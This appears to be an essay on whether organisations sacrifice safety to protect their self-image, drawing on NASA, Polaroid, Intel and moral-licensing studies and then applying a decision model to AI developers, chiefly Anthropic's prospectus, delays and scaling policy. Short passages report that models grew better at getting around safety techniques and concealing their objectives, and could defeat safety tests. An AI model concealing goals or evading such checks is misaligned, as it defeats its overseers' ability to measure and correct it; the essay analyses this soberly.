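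Other outsiders had reached similar conclusions before Columbia. The Challenger commission thought managers might have forgotten that the shuttle was still experimental, partly because of "their own well-nurtured image of the program". In 1990 a White House committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine found NASA too slow to respond to valid criticism. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had warned that if each flight had a 98 per cent chance of success, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia.

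Yet NASA accepted a good deal of criticism after Challenger. It grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the faulty joint and moved control of the programme to headquarters. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, adds that it reviewed every item on its list of critical parts, let engineers take part in the whole pre-launch review and brought astronauts into management. It resisted mainly over who would control safety. The commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over the whole agency, but NASA let each space centre keep its own safety staff, whose funding came from the programmes they checked. Pride may have made NASA's managers readier to admit a technical fault than a fault in how they ran the agency. They may also have been guarding their budgets, as managers do in agencies that don't see themselves as special.

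Lack of money is a strong rival explanation for the Columbia accident. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA had to make cuts because neither the White House nor Congress wanted to pay for all its plans. Self-image may explain why its leaders refused to drop any of those plans. The agency's head, Daniel Goldin, told an audience in 1994 that people had warned him budget cuts would affect shuttle safety, and that he thought this was "a bunch of crap".

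NASA declared the space shuttle "operational" in 1982, as if it were an airliner. Richard Truly, who ran the shuttle programme after Challenger, thought the word had fooled nobody in the programme but had sent the public a signal that NASA should not have sent. If he was right, NASA was managing its reputation, and the pressure to keep flying did not depend on its staff believing the image. Truly had an interest in defending his colleagues' judgement, but his remark shows how hard it is to tell a self-image from a public image when the same people maintain both.

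Howard Schwartz tried to explain why members would believe such an image. He wrote about Challenger in 1987 and developed the argument in a 1989 article, which Hudson (2016) quotes at length in *Failing to meet the Challenge(r)*. Schwartz thought that committed members see in their organisation the perfect self they would like to become, and called this the "organization ideal". A perfect organisation would never make a bad decision, so members defend the bad decisions their own organisation makes. Schwartz thought NASA's original bad decision was to build the shuttle cheaply. In his account, managers then promoted people for supporting the fiction, and honest staff withdrew, pretended or left. The organisation came to put its effort into acting out its ideal character instead of dealing with reality.

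The psychoanalytic part of this argument, in which members long for the time when they were the centre of a loving world, is almost impossible to test. The part about careers is much easier to check, by looking at whether critics of a project left and who took their jobs. Bryan O'Connor, the shuttle programme's director, resigned in 1996 after opposing a plan to move control back from headquarters to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. His resignation fits Schwartz's prediction, but in 2002, before Columbia's last flight, NASA brought him back to run its safety office, which an agency that wanted only admirers would have been very unlikely to do.

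### Vaughan's simpler explanation

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), the commission's report on Challenger led the sociologist Diane Vaughan to expect misconduct by calculating managers who broke rules to meet a schedule. But in the National Archives she found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. In her 1996 book, she called the process that led to the launch the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have considered alarming.

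Vaughan explains the process by the kinds of evidence that engineers saw. Some was mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some was weak, because an incident seemed so unusual that nobody expected it to happen again. After enough flights, the damage became so regular that it looked like normal operation. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the fault was tolerable. Engineers and managers passed that belief up to senior officials, who had no independent data with which to question it.

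The foam strikes followed this pattern closely. NASA's design rules forbade the fuel tank from shedding debris, but after Columbia's first flight in 1981 engineers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam came off in 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. When a 19-by-12-inch piece broke away in 1983, staff repaired the damaged tiles and marked the problem as resolved, but recorded no correction to the foam itself. Over the years they came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem to handle between flights.

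This account holds even if nobody at NASA thought the agency was perfect. Budget and schedule pressure made it hard to stop for a full analysis, and following the rules reassured people. As Vaughan told Discover, in *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, people at NASA came to believe that if they "followed all the rules, it would be safe to fly". This is very close to Giddens's protective cocoon, in which a routine gives people a feeling of safety that has little to do with the actual danger. Careful people can therefore cling to a routine that no longer protects them without defending any particular self-image.

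Vaughan's best evidence against the self-image account is that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that were clearly a threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Grounding the fleet for a cracked duct embarrasses NASA just as much as grounding it for foam. If managers were mostly protecting an image of reliability, they should have hesitated in both cases, but they hesitated only when the evidence was ambiguous.

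But people also decide what counts as ambiguous, and pride may affect that decision. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a critical review of Vaughan's book, Robert Allinson objects that her account makes managers look like parts in a machine when they had a warning and a choice. His objection is about blame, but it also matters for explaining the decision. A slow drift over many flights can explain why NASA considered the seals acceptable in general, but it explains less well why NASA's managers pushed back so hard against one specific warning.

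The Board's report includes both accounts without choosing between them. Vaughan largely wrote its eighth chapter, according to a note in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, and Brewer's "perfect place" comes from its fifth. Separating the two explanations would require a second agency with a modest view of itself, under the same pressure and with a similarly ambiguous hazard. If it drifted as NASA did, pride would not be needed to explain the accidents. The records are consistent with both factors contributing, but drift contributing more. Drift made the hazards look normal, and pride made outside objections easier to dismiss.

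### Polaroid and Intel

Polaroid, which made instant cameras, put only itself at risk. It began working on digital imaging early, in the 1980s, and its researchers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, as Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti described in 2000. The company did not start selling one until 1996, when dozens of competitors were already in the market. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

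Tripsas and Gavetti blame the delay on senior managers' beliefs. Polaroid had always sold cameras cheaply and made its profit on film, and its executives thought customers would always want a print to hold. The laboratories could adapt to digital technology, but a camera that needed no film didn't fit the executives' idea of Polaroid's business, and they kept looking for a digital product that would earn money the way film had.

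These are beliefs about how a company makes money, which is not quite the same as a self-image. Hamid Bouchikhi and John Kimberly argue more broadly in *Escaping the Identity Trap*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that an organisation's identity can be the main limit on its ability to adapt. A related note, *The Organizational Identity Trap*, lists Polaroid alongside Kmart, Xerox and Marks & Spencer as once-thriving companies that seemed unable to reinvent themselves. But a list of companies in trouble can't show how many others kept an old identity and prospered. Polaroid's executives also had a financial reason to delay, because film was far more profitable than digital cameras. Kodak became a major seller of digital cameras and still went bankrupt in 2012.

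Intel faced a similar choice and survived. Its founders set it up in 1968 to make memory chips, and for years its managers thought of it as a memory company. Japanese competitors reduced its share of the main memory market from more than 80 per cent in 1974 to about 3 per cent ten years later, according to Robert Burgelman's 1994 study. Intel's executives were slow to leave the business. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled asking the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the new boss would get out of memory chips. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

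By then much of the change had already happened. Intel's rule for allocating factory space favoured whichever product earned the most per silicon wafer. Middle managers who followed it moved capacity from memory chips to microprocessors, month by month, without asking what kind of company Intel was. When the executives decided to leave the memory business in 1985, only a small part of Intel's manufacturing still depended on it. Intel's daily work had changed before its view of itself did, as with Mitzen's waiter who slowly stops being an actor.

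Routines don't always protect a self-image. In Burgelman's case, Intel's allocation rule gradually weakened the company's old self-image because the rule responded to prices. But Intel saw new prices every month, and they were hard to dispute. NASA's staff had no comparable measure of how close each flight had come to disaster, and each safe return seemed to confirm that they were right.

### Does a good record excuse bad behaviour?

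Thinking of oneself as good might also do harm by making a lapse seem acceptable, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A person who has just done something decent, or sometimes only intends to, may feel entitled to do something less decent. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) cites experiments in which people who knew they could choose healthy food later were more willing to indulge now.

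Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong looked for the same pattern in companies in their 2013 paper, *License to Ill*. They studied the 49 firms on the 2002 Fortune 500 list whose chief executives had received enough press coverage, which meant at least ten articles of about 1,000 words. Sean Nealon of the University of California, Riverside, reported that firms that had behaved more socially responsibly in the past were more likely to act irresponsibly afterwards, with roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. The tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image, a trait Ormiston and Wong call moral identity symbolisation. How visibly a leader displays morality in public can differ a great deal from how much the leader privately cares about it.

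The finding is suggestive, but 49 firms with famous chief executives are a small and unusual sample. Firms that do more of everything will also have more good and bad actions to count. A company that expects trouble may also build up goodwill in advance, which would produce the same sequence for a different reason. Nealon's opening example is BP, whose chief executive, Tony Hayward, called its safety record among the best in the industry in 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. But an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had already killed 15 workers in 2005. BP is a better example of a leader overstating a company's safety than of a good company that allowed itself to lapse.

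In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger sample. They compared each company's social performance with a benchmark based on its own past and on similar companies. They predicted that managers of a company above the benchmark would feel virtuous and relax, while managers of one below it would feel ashamed and try harder. The supplement, *Managerial Moral Self-Regulation and the Microfoundations of Corporate Social (Ir)Responsibility*, reports results from more than 7,400 yearly observations that fit both predictions. Each point above the benchmark for similar companies was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in the score for irresponsible conduct over the next year. A second database, built from news and regulatory reports of misconduct, showed the same pattern.

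Regression to the mean could produce much of this without any moral psychology, since a company that does unusually well or badly one year will tend to be closer to the average the next. Perkins and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid this problem by manipulating people's moral self-image directly, but the participants were completing decision tasks, not running companies.

They also found that chief executives who put achievement and control first showed more licensing after a good year and tried less to make amends after a bad one. Both responses were weaker in companies with many short-term investors, who leave managers less freedom. A leader's self-image should therefore matter most in a company where few outsiders can overrule its leader.

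*Moral Licensing at the Top* looks for licensing in chief executives, treating prestigious awards as a sign that a leader has gained moral credit. But awards tend to follow success, so a firm may behave differently after one for reasons unrelated to how virtuous its leader feels. The field experiment in John List and Fatemeh Momeni's *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* is less prone to such problems, because they hired the workers themselves, more than 1,500 in all, and told only some of them about the firm's good works. Introducing social responsibility led 24 per cent more workers to shirk their main duties. This is good evidence that an employer's virtue can make its staff less careful, at least in short-term jobs where nobody's safety depends on the work.

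The psychological evidence for licensing is weaker than these company studies imply. In 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat one of the best-known licensing experiments and failed each time. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott later reanalysed the published studies and found that the average effect became small or disappeared once they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. A meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found licensing mainly in studies where other people were watching the participants. If that holds up, licensing may have more to do with reputation than with self-image, in companies as well as in individuals.

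Good conduct does not always lead to a lapse. *New study examines the decision-making process of company executives*, from the University of New Hampshire, describes a survey in which some leaders of companies with strong social programmes based their decisions on the good they had already done, while others thought harder about whom a decision would affect. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a review that discusses Volkswagen and Enron, suggests that a sincerely held moral identity may prevent licensing. This fits Ormiston and Wong's finding about public display. However, it also lets defenders of the theory explain any lapse by calling the company insincere, so researchers would have to measure sincerity before the lapse.

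### Ontological security inside companies

Few researchers have applied ontological security itself to companies. Da Silva and Jensen (2022) come closest, in *Cyber security is a dark art*. They interviewed 15 chief information security officers, who protect a company's computer systems, and six other senior leaders, at 18 mostly multinational companies based in Britain. Senior managers tended to find cyber security frightening and hard to understand, and relied on the security officer to interpret it for them, much as people once relied on soothsayers. Da Silva and Jensen argue that hacking therefore threatens a company's sense of what it is as well as its data, and that the company comes to see itself as protected when it responds to hacking.

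Appointing an expert could therefore calm managers without making the company much safer, which would be a symbolic safety measure. Da Silva and Jensen did not compare how well the companies resisted attacks, so they can't say how often this happens. Most of their interviewees were security officers, who gain influence when colleagues are afraid, and they describe some of what these officers do as self-serving. A data breach costs money and can end careers, so a board also has ordinary reasons to be frightened.

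### When a self-image makes people safer

Whether an organisation protects its self-image at the cost of safety depends a good deal on what its members are proud of. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the investigators of the Columbia accident say that NASA officials, when first briefing them on safety programmes, described a cautious agency in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The investigators found that this picture "did not reflect reality" and that safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support them. People who believe their organisation is already safe have little reason to welcome a warning that it isn't, and may take it as an insult.

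During Apollo, by contrast, NASA's engineers were proud of their testing and attention to detail, and they accepted that failure was always possible in space. Ignoring a warning would have gone against that self-image. Apollo was dangerous too, and a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, but the engineers then spent well over a year redesigning the spacecraft before they let anyone fly in it. NASA later kept much the same story about itself, but came to take pride in its achievements rather than in how it worked.

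The US Navy's submarine service offers a longer test. In 1963 it lost the submarine Thresher with all 129 people on board, and it responded with a certification programme called SUBSAFE, which covers the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. It teaches its staff about the Thresher, and from 1996 its nuclear propulsion branch taught thousands of them about Challenger as well. Staff learn to see themselves as members of a service that has failed before and could fail again, so bad news is consistent with their self-image. But the Navy also gave its safety engineers authority that programme managers could not override, which NASA never did after Challenger, and that authority may explain more of the Navy's safety record than its self-image does.

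## What would the claim predict for an AI developer?

The prediction depends on whose safety the company would be giving up. A country that fights a losing war loses its own soldiers and territory, and NASA and the US Navy lost their own crews. Most of the people an unsafe AI model might harm don't work for the company that built it and may never have used its products. A developer can therefore expose the public to a large risk while taking only a small one itself.

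Anthropic's prospectus shows that an AI developer has formal reasons to add up its own losses but few to add up other people's. Anthropic filed the prospectus, the document a company has to publish before it first sells shares to the public, in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the filing treats job losses and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic and does not count the harm to everyone else. This is no sign of bad faith, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors about risks to the company. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement",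 to cover the harm to others.

A company also can't lose more than it owns. If it could pay at most $2 billion, it would bear a tenth of a $20 billion disaster and a hundredth of a $200 billion one. Its share shrinks as the disaster grows, so financial self-interest is a particularly weak restraint on the worst accidents. Human extinction is a partial exception, because it would kill the company's leaders too. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. But the whole industry contributes to that danger, and any one release probably changes it only slightly, while the revenue from the release goes to one company.

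### Three meanings of "giving up safety"

The company-survival reading, on which a developer puts its own business at risk to keep its self-image, is the closest match to the claim about states. It predicts that a company will refuse to act out of character even when refusing endangers a large part of its revenue and giving in would save it. A company that holds firm when the stakes are small but gives in when they become serious would count against this reading.

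Only a very large loss would test this reading at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. It could survive losing a big customer. However, he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only if its revenue keeps growing, so a long pause in development could threaten the business.

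If a safety-focused company did risk its business in this way, the public would probably be safer. The claim is more worrying if "safety" means the public's safety, because the company then protects its self-image while other people bear the danger. On that reading, the claim predicts that a developer proud of being the leader will cut its safety testing short when a rival overtakes it, and by more than a developer in the same commercial position that doesn't care about leading. If both cut their testing by the same amount, self-image doesn't help explain the cuts.

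The public-safety reading is harder to apply to a company that is proud of being careful, since the obvious way to protect that image is to be careful. The self-image could still do harm indirectly. Like NASA's managers, the company's staff might dismiss a warning because they think of themselves as careful, or they might settle for measures that make them feel careful without lowering the risk.

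On the routine reading, which doesn't require pride, a company may keep up a safety habit because it is familiar and reassuring, even after the habit has stopped protecting anyone. This is most likely to happen with safety tests. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned, meaning how closely they behave as their developers intend. The routine reading predicts that a developer will keep relying on a test to approve releases after its own staff have good evidence that models can defeat it, with little debate about what should replace it. A developer that openly debates the problem and soon changes the test would be evidence against this reading.

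Staff might also keep using a weak test because nobody has a better one, so the prediction applies only where a better test exists. Anthropic has been frank about the problem, which suggests a flexible attitude, but a company's lawyers have their own reasons to list as many risks as they can.

### A small decision model

In *Economics and Identity* (2000), the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton put self-image and money into the same calculation. In the standard account, a person's utility, meaning how well off they are by their own standards, depends on what they and other people do. Akerlof and Kranton add a term for identity, which rises when people behave as they think someone of their kind should and falls when they don't. This can explain conduct that looks self-destructive to outsiders. One of their examples is mountaineering, where George Loewenstein had argued that facing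 extreme discomfort and danger strengthens a climber's sense of self.

A climber bears most of the danger personally. A model for an AI developer also needs a term for harm to other people, and a simple version is:

value = M + wI − hD

M is the commercial gain from a decision. I is +1 if the decision fits the company's self-image and −1 if it doesn't, and w is how much the company cares about that fit. D is the expected harm to the public, and h is the share of that harm the company bears.

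Suppose the company has a new model ready. Releasing it now brings a commercial gain of 10 and an expected public harm of 20. Delaying it for more safety work lowers the gain to 6 and the harm to 8. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such quantities for a real company. The table gives the value of each choice in five situations.

| Share of harm borne (h) | Self-image | Release now | Delay | Choice |
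|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 8 | 5.2 | Release |
| 0.1 | Careful, w = 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | Delay |
| 0.5 | None | 0 | 2 | Delay |
| 0.5 | Leader, w = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Release |
| 0.1 | Careful, w = 1.5, with a symbolic measure costing 0.5 | 9 | 6.7 | Release |

A company that bears a tenth of the harm and has no self-image to protect releases the model, because releasing is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to it and delaying is worth 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, a difference of 2.8. If the company sees itself as careful, releasing counts as −1 for its self-image and delaying as +1, which shifts the comparison by 2w in favour of delay. It then delays only if w is above 1.4. Delaying makes the public safer, but the company gives up 2.8 in material terms.

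If the company bears half the harm, perhaps because courts make it pay for more of the damage, it delays even without a self-image, because delaying is worth 2 to it and releasing is worth 0. But if it sees itself as the leading laboratory, so that releasing fits its self-image and waiting does not, it releases anyway when w is above 1. Releasing leaves it worse off materially and raises the expected harm to the public from 8 to 20. This is the model's closest equivalent to a state that accepts danger to keep its self-image, and here the public shares the danger.

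The last row adds a symbolic safety measure, an act that confirms a safety-focused self-image without reducing risk, such as setting up a review committee whose advice nobody has to follow. Without the committee, the company with w = 1.5 would narrowly choose to delay the release. Once it spends 0.5 on the committee, it can release the model and still feel careful, which is worth 9 to it, compared with 6.7 for delay. Both options now fit its self-image, so the self-image no longer affects the choice between them. Expected public harm goes back up to 20, the same as if the company had never cared about being careful.

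Caring more about being careful wouldn't make the company more likely to choose a delay, because a higher w raises the value of both options equally. The company would prefer the committee to a delay as long as the committee lowers the company's payoff by less than 2.8. But the company has to believe in the committee, because releasing the model still counts as out of character if staff think the committee is just for show.

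Some companies might not need the committee. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. In the model, a company that is sure of its good intentions can count a release as careful behaviour without doing anything extra. Unlike moral licensing, this requires no past good deeds. The company might also be right that the public is better off if the company has the strongest model. D would then be lower than outsiders think, but showing this would take evidence about harm, not just the company's sincerity.

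The symbolic measure also helps distinguish a wish to feel careful from concern for other people. Leaders who cared about the public for its own sake would act as though h were higher than it is, but they would have no reason to fund a committee that costs 0.5 and leaves D unchanged. A company that repeatedly pays for measures its own experts think useless is therefore protecting either its self-image or its reputation.

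A formula like this implies that a company trades self-image against money at a steady rate, which may be wrong. Understanding Society (2012), a blog on the philosophy of social science, agrees with Akerlof and Kranton that identity affects conduct, but doubts that adding an identity term to a utility function represents that effect adequately. Some people never consider certain acts for any amount of money, and a weight of 1.5 doesn't describe them well.

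The model also doesn't cover the routine reading, because someone following a routine in Mitzen's strict sense doesn't weigh options. This difference can be tested. A company that weighs self-image against money should change its decision when M or D changes enough, while one following a routine should carry on regardless. If a developer reconsiders a question each time the stakes change, routine is a poor explanation of its behavior.

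### Avoiding a circular explanation

Nobody can observe w or I directly, so an analyst could make the model fit any decision. The analyst could explain a release by saying the company sees itself as the leader, and a delay by saying it sees itself as careful. Mitzen raises the same problem with theories that sort states into peaceful and aggressive types. If behaviour alone revealed a state's type, she writes, "the theory would be tautological." Explanations of Sweden's decision to join NATO face the same objection.

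As with states, the remedy is to establish a company's self-image from earlier texts and write down which choice would fit that self-image before looking at what the company did. Ideally, the person reading the texts wouldn't know the outcome. That is difficult with famous companies, but a researcher could remove the names or use lesser-known decisions.

Anthropic has published plenty of texts that describe how it sees itself. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its constitution for its model Claude, quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), calls building a technology the company considers dangerous "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers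 at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Amodei's essay and the passage in the constitution both describe a careful company, but either could justify holding a model back or releasing it, so neither outcome would count as a success for the theory. That leaves fewer test cases, limited to choices that are clearly out of character, such as knowingly releasing a model without a safeguard that the company had called essential.

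Events in the autumn of 2026 show why the dates matter. Two days after the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, because the company thought the whole industry had to slow down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Someone relying on Mowshowitz's reading would probably not have forecast this. The self-image in Amodei's essay of 30 November matches the decision perfectly, but only because the essay announced the decision it was supposed to predict. A six-week delay is also much less than slowing the whole frontier, so Mowshowitz may still be right that Anthropic would not do that on its own.

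A similar test of the weight w is to estimate it from one decision and apply it to another. A company that gives up 2.8 to stay in character has a w of at least 1.4. It should therefore stay in character a month later when that means giving up only 1. If it doesn't, and its self-image and available options haven't changed, the explanation has failed.

### Telling self-image from marketing

Even a self-image taken from earlier texts may be a sales pitch. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way for developers around the world to slow down or pause together. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Thompson has some sympathy for people who dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing.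 In April the company had announced Mythos Preview, a model it called too dangerous for general release, and two months later it publicly released Fable, a version with guardrails. He also says that Fable impressed him and that the caution may have been justified.

A sincere company and a cynical one could publish the same statements, so the evidence has to come from what a company does when statements aren't enough. Some of that conduct is hidden from customers and journalists, such as how developers use their own models internally, often before release. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misbehaviour in internal use could undermine that work. If Anthropic's staff see the company as careful, they should monitor these models about as closely as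 the danger warrants, even though outsiders wouldn't notice a lapse. Lax internal monitoring alongside strict public safeguards would suggest that the safeguards are marketing.

How a company behaves when unobserved is hard to study, because observing it can change its behavior. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They can report on things the public could not see before, but staff now know that someone is watching. Records from before the evaluators arrived would be better evidence of how the company behaves unwatched.

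A company can also show that its self-image is genuine by making a sacrifice that brings it no reward. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. These may well have been large sacrifices. But by publicising them he also gained credit with recruits and officials, which offset some of the loss. A sacrifice would be more convincing if the company kept quiet about it, or if it were too large for any plausible gain in reputation to offset.

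Amodei's Race to the Top makes such sacrifices harder to find, because the better the strategy works, the less a company loses by being careful. An analyst who finds no unrewarded sacrifices at Anthropic therefore can't conclude that the company is insincere.

These questions apply to the November delay, which Amodei said no specific incident had prompted. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable. Reassigning that many specialists is a much larger sacrifice than setting up a committee, which suggests that the delay was more than symbolic. But the staff and time committed don't show whether the company achieved its stated aims, which were to align the model better and to improve the security around its weights, the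 files that someone would need to copy it. The delay will have been substantive if the company set targets for these aims beforehand and waits longer if it misses them, but closer to symbolic if training starts in January whether or not either has improved.

Internal documents, particularly messages that staff wrote before a decision, could show more clearly than any public act whether a developer was protecting its self-image or its reputation. If colleagues who know the facts reject an option because "we don't do that", without mentioning who might find out, they are probably expressing a self-image, whereas colleagues who mostly discuss how the option would look are managing a reputation. These documents usually come out through lawsuits, leaks or official inquiries, often years later, and staff who expect a lawsuit may write with one in mind.

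A prospectus is an imperfect substitute, but companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, and investors are not an obvious audience for moral display. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as it could, and that it played down how much it would give up for safety. This looks like tailoring the message to the audience, as a marketer would. A sincere company might also avoid alarming investors, but if it were planning large sacrifices, it would have good legal reasons to tell them. On the other hand, Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its public statements about AI risk as something opponents could use against it in court. That legal risk would give a company that treated safety purely as marketing a reason to talk about danger less.

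Staff reactions are the easiest of these signs to observe, because people resign and say why. If employees share the company's self-image, they should object when the company acts against it, and some should leave even if they lose money by doing so. Employees who had always seen the safety talk as marketing would have little reason to be upset.

But employees can sincerely hold a self-image that their company encouraged to save money. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, show how this works. In their model, a worker's utility is:

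U = ln y − e + I<sub>c</sub> − t<sub>c</sub>|e*(c) − e|

Here y is income, e is effort, and c is whether the worker feels like an insider or an outsider at the firm. I<sub>c</sub> is the satisfaction of belonging to that group. The last term is the discomfort of putting in more or less effort than the group's ideal, e*(c), and t<sub>c</sub> is how much deviating from that ideal hurts. Insiders believe they should work hard, so they do so for lower pay and smaller bonuses. If the saving is large enough, the firm gains by spending money to turn outsiders into insiders.

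Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to give staff an identity most where effort is hard to observe, where a great deal depends on that effort, and where creating the identity costs little. Their main example is the US Army, whose recruits often join because they already like what it stands for. Safety research at an AI developer seems to fit well. A manager can't easily tell how hard someone looked for a flaw they didn't find, and many recruits are already committed to the cause. So a wave of resignations would show that the staff believed in the company's self-image, but not that its leaders did. The leaders' response would reveal more. If they offer more money to the people threatening to leave but stand by the decision those people object to, they are treating the self-image as part of the pay.

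### What profit, reputation and competition would predict

A company that cared only about profit would compare M − hD for each option. With the illustrative numbers, it would release the model if it bore less than a third of the harm. Stricter liability laws or more expensive insurance would make it more careful, but a new mission statement would not. Two companies with the same costs and customers would behave alike, even if they described themselves differently.

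A company seeking profit usually has reason to release early. Thompson points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that free alternatives, mostly from China, soon imitate. The companies therefore have to make money from an advantage before it disappears. But a profit-seeking company might also hold a model back, for instance because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone or doesn't want rivals to train their own models on the outputs. A delay is therefore weak evidence against the profit motive. Much stronger evidence would be a company turning down a lucrative sale that carries little legal risk, and gaining nothing later from having refused.

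A company concerned with its reputation would be more careful where people are watching. It would also adopt symbolic measures, but so would a company protecting its self-image, so we can't tell the two motives apart by those measures. The timing of its caution might help, because reputation matters most when an audience is about to decide something. Ortutay notes that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. If it had wanted to impress people buying shares in the offering, it would have announced the delay earlier. But lawmakers were a plausible audience, because Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new legislation, and a company that has just slowed down voluntarily is in a better position to ask for a law that slows everyone.

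If competition is the main influence, a developer's caution should depend on what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's stated position on pausing does depend on this. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that pausing alone would be easier to arrange, but argued that it would mostly give the lead to developers that continued.

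In the decision model, competition can reduce the commercial gain from delaying a release, perhaps from 6 to 3 if customers leave for a rival during the delay. A careful company that bears a tenth of the harm would then delay only if w were above 2.9, compared with 1.4 before. Delay may also protect the public less, because a rival might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. A company could therefore care a great deal about safety and still release, so a release under heavy competition is weak evidence about its self-image.

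Companies' decisions when competitive pressure eases are better evidence. A company that had been rushing only because of its rivals should slow down once it is far ahead or they slow down, but one whose self-image depends on being first would still have a reason to hurry.

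## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause, and does the theory explain it?

Anthropic dropped the promise because it had concluded that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead. That reason explains most of what Anthropic changed and what it left in place, without any theory of self-image. The simplest version of the theory predicts that Anthropic would have kept the promise, since it was central to the policy that had set the company apart from its rivals.

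### How the promise changed between 2023 and 2026

The first RSP, of September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for instance, is for models that could help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons. It requires better protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers. Under the pause commitment, Anthropic would stop training a model or hold back its release if the model was going to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

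The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate. After this change, an ordinary competitor's carelessness could release Anthropic from its promise.

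Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. The table compares it with the version it replaced.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release, unless the exception applies | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Planned for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
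| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

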